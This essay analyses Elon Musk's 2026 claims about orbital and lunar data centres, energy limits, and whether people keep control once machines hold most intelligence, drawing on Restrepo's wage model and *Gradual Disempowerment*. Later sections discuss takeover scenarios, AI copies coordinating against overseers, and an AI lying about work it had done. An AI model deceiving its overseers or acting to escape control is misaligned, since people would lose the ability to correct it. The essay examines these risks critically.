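On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters were worried about electricity bills, land use and who makes local decisions (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*), as well as pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

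When a town votes against a data centre, the project usually moves elsewhere. Industrial Info Resources, which tracks construction, still counted $160 billion of American data-centre projects due to start in the last quarter of 2026. Developers would find it harder to avoid action by a large state. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that costs Texas a projected $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

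### Musk's case for orbit

Musk wants to avoid slow grids and permits by putting the computers in space. He told Patel in February 2026 that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months, "maybe 30 months", which means by February 2029 or perhaps August 2028. He said a solar panel there produces about five times as much power as on the ground and needs no batteries because the Sun never sets. He expects that within five years SpaceX will launch more AI each year than the total then running on Earth.

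Patel objected that energy is only 10–15% of the lifetime cost of a data centre. At Stargate's price, energy would cost roughly $5.5–8 billion per gigawatt. Musk assumes that satellites will provide 100 kilowatts per ton, so satellites supplying a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tons. Orbit would be cheaper only if everything it adds, including launch, solar panels and radiators, cost less than about $550–830 per kilogram. SpaceX has charged several times that for launch alone on its Falcon 9 rocket, so the plan depends on Starship, its much larger reusable rocket, becoming very cheap to fly.

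Musk replied that the real problem was getting electricity at all. That is a better argument than the one about cost. If a chip is useful for five years, each year spent waiting for power wastes a fifth of its life, and that loss could easily exceed the whole electricity bill. But the argument holds only if the wait for rockets is shorter than the wait for the grid. Patel calculated that 100 gigawatts a year would take about 10,000 Starship launches, more than one an hour. Musk thought 20 or 30 ships could make that many flights.

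Satellites can cool their chips, but the radiators add weight. Space has no air to carry heat away, so satellites have to radiate it. By the standard formula for thermal radiation, a flat panel at 60 °C radiates at most about 1,400 watts per square metre from its two sides. A gigawatt of chips would need at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiator, plus more than 3 square kilometres of solar panels. At 100 kilowatts per ton, the whole satellite, including panels, radiators and chips, could weigh only about 3 kilograms per square metre of solar panel.

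Repairs would be harder still. Musk said that running chips on the ground first would expose the faulty ones, and that the rest were "quite reliable". Suppose 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them. Over five years, the satellites would lose an average of about 12% of their computing, which would roughly cancel the savings from free electricity. When Patel asked how the chips would withstand radiation and why that would be easier than building more turbines, Musk answered only the part about turbines. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz replies "No" to the 36-month prediction and argues that slow growth in electricity supply is a policy choice that governments could change.

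On 25 November the American communications regulator, the FCC, cleared SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites, called Starmind (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). Six days later Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its newest AI computer that it redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Orbital computing could begin in 2027, according to Griessel (2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*), but none of these reports establishes what a working satellite will cost.

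The full million satellites could carry 175 gigawatts, according to the trading site article *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026). That is slightly more than all human brains use. By Musk's weight estimate, launching them would take about 17,500 Starship flights, or two years of hourly launches. They would also be hard to pay for. According to *xAI Blasts Off*, SpaceX planned to raise about $50 billion from its share sale. At Stargate's price, that would buy less than one gigawatt on the ground.

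The company is still expanding on Earth. In November, its Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### The Moon and a millionth of the Sun

Musk thinks rockets can launch a terawatt a year from Earth. To go beyond that, he wants to make solar panels and radiators from the silicon and aluminium in lunar soil, then send finished satellites into deep space with a mass driver, a long electromagnetic launcher. He told Diamandis in March that a mass driver could be running on the Moon in ten years.

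Musk wants the launcher to send up a petawatt of satellites a year. At 100 kilowatts per ton, that is 10 billion tons, about five times the weight of steel the world makes annually. Musk said the chips could come from Earth because they are light. But he told Patel that a gigawatt on the ground powers about 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and at that rate a petawatt a year would require hundreds of billions of chips annually. The Moon could solve his shortages of sunlight and launch fuel, but adding a petawatt a year would make the chip shortage far worse.

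A millionth of the Sun's output is about 100 million times Earth's electricity use, though Musk told Diamandis it was a million times. In StationLM's transcript, he based this on the assumption that civilisation uses about a trillionth of the Sun's output, but its electricity use is closer to a hundred-trillionth.

A SpaceX memo in February said that a millionth of the Sun's energy is "over a million times" what civilisation uses, as quoted by TechRadar. That is true but a large understatement, because the multiple is roughly 22 million even when civilisation's use of all forms of energy, about 17 terawatts, is counted.

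The mistake doesn't affect Musk's conclusion that such growth has to happen in space. Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, according to Business Chief's *Inside Elon Musk's Strategic SpaceX-xAI Merger*, and a million times today's electricity use would be 20 times that.

### What fits on Earth

The table shows how much power machines would need to pass each threshold, first with early-2026 chips and then with chips that do 18 times as much computing per watt. Efficiency would improve that much in ten years if it rose by a third each year.

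| Threshold | Chips of early 2026 | Chips 18 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in watts | 166 gigawatts | 166 gigawatts |
| Parity in FLOP/s, 10¹³ per brain | 52 gigawatts | 3 gigawatts |
| Parity in FLOP/s, 10¹⁵ per brain | 5 terawatts | 290 gigawatts |
| Humans at 1% in FLOP/s, 10¹³ per brain | 5 terawatts | 290 gigawatts |
| Humans at 1% in watts | 16 terawatts | 16 terawatts |
| Humans at 1% in FLOP/s, 10¹⁵ per brain | 510 terawatts | 29 terawatts |
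| Machines at a million times the human total in watts | 166,000 terawatts | 166,000 terawatts |

A few hundred gigawatts looks reachable on Earth in the 2030s, since the world's electricity supply grows by 290 gigawatts in less than two and a half years. Musk's date for parity is harder to meet. If AI's power use grows 25% a year and chips keep improving by a third a year, total computation grows about 1.7-fold a year. On the central brain estimate, machines would then match humanity in late 2036, about five years after Musk expects. At that pace, they would match it by early 2032 only if a brain were equivalent to just 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or so. That is within Carlsmith's range, so Musk's date is still possible without satellites.

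Sixteen terawatts is about two and a half times the electricity the world would use in 2050, even if its use doubled by then. There is enough sunlight to generate that much. By Patel's figures, solar panels producing an average of one terawatt would cover 1% of the land area of the United States, so 16 terawatts would need 16% of it, or an equal area spread around the world. The obstacles are money, permits and the speed of construction, and building in orbit would remove only some of them. A millionfold lead in watts, however, would take nearly all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

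Better chips could reduce the human share of all computation to 1% without either. At the same growth rates, the central estimate is that this would happen around 2045, with AI using a little under 2 terawatts. But chips would then have to do each brain's worth of computing on about 2 watts, a tenth of what a brain uses and about a three-hundredth of what chips needed in early 2026.

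## Would a tiny share of intelligence mean a tiny share of income and control?

Musk told Patel it was "difficult to imagine" that people with about 1% of the combined intelligence would be in charge of AI. He said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological.

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, because nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of humans. According to *Elon Musk on AI*, he said the gap between AI and humans would be vastly greater than the gap "between AI and chimpanzees". He must have meant the gap between humans and chimpanzees, since taken literally, his words would put chimpanzees closer to AI than humans are. Cockatoo's transcript has the same wording, so the slip was probably his own. In December he extended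 the comparison to countries. In Huxiu's translation, he said their wars and alliances would look to a superintelligence like those of chimpanzee groups that attack each other and make up a few days later.

Musk's conclusion needs three premises:

1. People will have about 1% of all intelligence, counted in a way that reflects what people and machines can get done.
2. The machines will pursue aims that differ from people's.
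3. When aims differ, the side with far more intelligence gets its way, whatever the law says.

### A small share is different from a gap in ability

People could end up with 1% of all intelligence even if no machine were smarter than they are, as in the earlier example of a trillion average office workers. Chimpanzees are in a different position, because each is less able than a person. The brains of a trillion chimpanzees would use far more power in total than all human brains do, but the chimpanzees still wouldn't run our cities.

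The chimpanzee comparison therefore fits an AI that far outperforms every individual human, and the human share of total intelligence adds little to it. The number of AIs can also matter, since a trillion AIs as capable as an average worker could overpower eight billion people, but only if they acted together.

Chimpanzees also didn't make humans or choose what humans would want. Musk pointed to this difference in the December interview. Tesla is building its Optimus robot in the shape of a person, so "to Optimus, we are the gods", as Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026) quotes him.

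### Would a curious AI look after people?

Musk hopes that machines will want people to do well even if people can't control the machines. The stated mission of his AI company, xAI, is to understand the universe, and he argued that an AI with this aim would want to see how humanity develops. Patel objected that people also try to understand the universe, but they don't spread chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead.

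Patel asked if that was the best people could hope for. Musk thought an AI with the right values would do better, and cited Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people. But this answer relies on the AI having good values as well as curiosity. Patel also pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, and that this was no reason to want them to have more power. Musk said scientists who can't escape such a system will work within it. That explains how they could do good physics, but it supports Patel's point, because their search for truth didn't change which governments got their weapons.

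Mowshowitz adds that if an AI only wants to know where humanity is going, the easiest answer to find is "nowhere". Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities and that an AI might not stick to its mission.

In December Musk gave a more practical reason to keep people around. He said nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas people have shown that they can adapt to life on Earth, so he thinks humans should remain as a last safeguard. Even a selfish AI might want one, in case a fault shared by all its copies disabled them at once. To serve as a backup, people would need to keep the skills, equipment and authority to take over, which means keeping some control. But a selfish AI might decide that a few thousand people were enough, or build a sturdier backup of its own.

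Musk also recalled a proposal, made years ago at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, that AI should maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. People could then run their own lives without controlling the AI. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh people's freedoms against each other, because one person's freedom to build a factory can limit another's freedom to enjoy a quiet garden.

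### Wages when computers can do all the work

Money buys influence, so what people earn affects how much control they have. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, works out what would happen to wages in an economy with AGI. He defines AGI as knowing how to do any work with computing, however much that takes. He assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit and that markets are competitive, so workers and computers each earn what they add to output.

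He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy, food and science. Other work is "supplementary", and his examples include hospitality, crafts and academic economics. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. From then on, employers won't pay a person more than the computing that would replace them:

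wage = price of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

Wages don't fall to zero, because a computer that does one job can't do another at the same time. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, relate this to the common comparison of people with ants. Even an AI vastly superior to people might trade with them, because it would have to give up something else to do their work.

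Suppose an island has 100 workers, and a rack of computers can do any worker's job. A rack rents for $60,000 a year, so that is also the wage. If workers asked for more, firms would rent racks instead.

| Racks on the island | Wage | All wages | All income | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | $60,000 | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |
| 400 | $60,000 | $6 million | $30 million | 20% |
| 1,900 | $60,000 | $6 million | $120 million | 5% |
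| 10,000 | $60,000 | $6 million | $606 million | 0.99% |

Nobody's wage has fallen, but labour's share has dropped from 60%, about its level in the United States today, to below 1%. In the model, this share can't exceed

human computing ÷ (human computing + machine computing)

This is the same calculation as the human share of intelligence, except that "human computing" here means the computing needed to replace people's work, which may be more or less than their brains perform. If machines had more than 99 times that amount, wages would make up less than 1% of all income. Measured this way, Musk's claim about intelligence also applies to wages.

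It doesn't apply yet, because today's AI can't do some jobs no matter how much computing power it has. In the long run, the share could fall far below 1%. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computing people might eventually build. Eight billion brains would then account for less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

### What the steady wage depends on

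The island's wage stays the same because replacing a worker always takes one rack. If better software let each rack do two people's work in every job, each rack would produce twice as much and rent for twice as much, so wages wouldn't change. But if the improvement applied only to translation, translators' wages would fall by about half unless they could switch to other work. Restrepo expects sudden losses like this if software limits automation, and more gradual change if computing power does.

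He proves that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could earn more by setting up a zone without AI and working as before. However, he accepts that this argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He expects AGI to increase the supply of both, and calculates that wages and land rents together would rise in any case, though tenants whose rent rose by more than their pay would still be worse off.

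Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. In the paper, however, he calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work. Leaving this work to people wouldn't protect labour's share of income, because they would earn less than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If they earned more, firms would automate their jobs.

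The assumption that computing can replace all work is more doubtful where customers want a human being. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for the lack of human touch, for example with an AI therapist that never tires and knows the patient perfectly. If he is wrong, and the islanders always spend 5% of their income on human company and performance, labour's share of income can't fall below 5%. With 10,000 racks, the average wage would then be about $300,000.

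### Who owns the computers

A labour share below 1% doesn't mean that people receive less than 1% of all income, because people can also own the racks and collect rent on them. If the 100 islanders own all 10,000 racks equally, each gets $6 million a year on top of the wage. If one islander owns them all, that person gets 99% of the island's income and each of the other 99 gets only the $60,000 wage. People receive all the income in both cases, and their share would fall below 1% only if machines or other non-human owners held nearly all the racks.

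Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing out the income from it. On the island, a 10% tax on rack income would give each person $600,000, ten times the wage. But the 99 people without racks would get this money only if the owner and the machines obeyed the tax law.

### Whether influence depends on being useful

Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". A small share of intelligence would therefore weaken people in one direct way, whatever goals the machines have, because threatening to stop work would give people less power. On the island, a general strike would cut output by 60% when there are 67 racks, but by only 1% when there are 10,000.

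Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people have much of their influence because governments and companies need them. Voting and choosing what to buy give people some control over society, but governments and companies also have to treat them reasonably well because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The paper cites historical research that traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to this need. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

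In their account, people could lose control even if AI never tried to seize power and its abilities never improved suddenly. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Those rivals could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people with AI.

They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can pay more. Relative disempowerment is close to what Restrepo's model implies for people who live on wages, and absolute disempowerment could follow if land and energy stayed scarce.

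*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. People might interrupt it, though local votes against data centres, like those in November, usually move the projects elsewhere. If firms also adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments could have decades to respond. The argument shows that being needed protects people, but does not establish whether anything else could as well.

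### When the less able direct the more able

Pensioners show that people can have influence without being economically productive. Most do no paid work, but in rich democracies they receive a large part of public spending and politicians compete for their votes. The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because younger voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them their own reasons to keep pensions. An AI would have neither of these reasons to support humans.

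Owning an organization or holding office also lets people direct others who know far more than they do. A hospital board with no medical training can dismiss a surgeon, and an elected minister can overrule a department full of experts. This works because the experts need their salaries, other experts can check what they say, and courts and police will enforce the board's or minister's decision. People could use one AI to check another, but copies of the same model miss many of the same errors. If AI also ran the courts and the police, the people in charge would have nobody else to enforce their decisions.

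A few officers can command thousands of soldiers who could easily overpower them. Each soldier obeys partly because he expects the others to obey. Copies of one AI might act together much more easily than soldiers can, since each copy could predict what the rest would do.

Oil states offer a rough test of what happens when governments stop depending on their citizens' taxes. Several Gulf monarchies provide generous benefits and few political rights. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so they have never lost their usefulness in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

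AI should be easier to control in one respect, because developers can try to shape its aims before anyone uses it, whereas a surgeon arrives with personal ambitions. Musk told Patel he wants "debuggers" that trace a mistaken or deceptive thought back to its origin in training. He also called reality "the best verifier", because an engine that breaks the laws of physics won't work. Patel answered that an AI could design a working engine and still lie about what it had done. Nobody can yet reliably rule this out.

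Kulveit and colleagues argue that even reliable obedience wouldn't be enough to protect most people's power, because an AI that faithfully serves a company may help that company gain power over everyone else.

Greater intelligence therefore doesn't always bring control, contrary to Musk's third premise. But the arrangements that let less able people stay in charge have always relied on other people to enforce them, and it is uncertain whether they would work if people no longer did so.

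### The same share with different outcomes

In every row of this table, machines have 99% of all intelligence and do nearly all the work.

| The machines' owners and aims | People's share of income | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Many people own them, and they follow instructions | 100%, widely spread | Voters and owners |
| One company owns them, and they follow its instructions | 100%, mostly for the company's owners | The company |
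| They own themselves but respect property law | About 1% from wages, plus income from land and other property | Mostly the machines |
| They pursue their own aims and ignore the law | Whatever the machines allow | The machines |

We can't tell from the 1% share which row we would end up in, but the share does affect how easily people could recover from a mistake. If AI systems with a tenth of the world's ability turned out to have harmful aims, people and other machines could use the remaining nine tenths to stop them. If the harmful systems had 99%, only 1% would be left to stop them.

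People can also decide whether to build machines on that scale. Musk told The Economist that he saw no way to stop AI's momentum, and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, says people can still call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. A ban would be easiest to enforce before machines could resist it.
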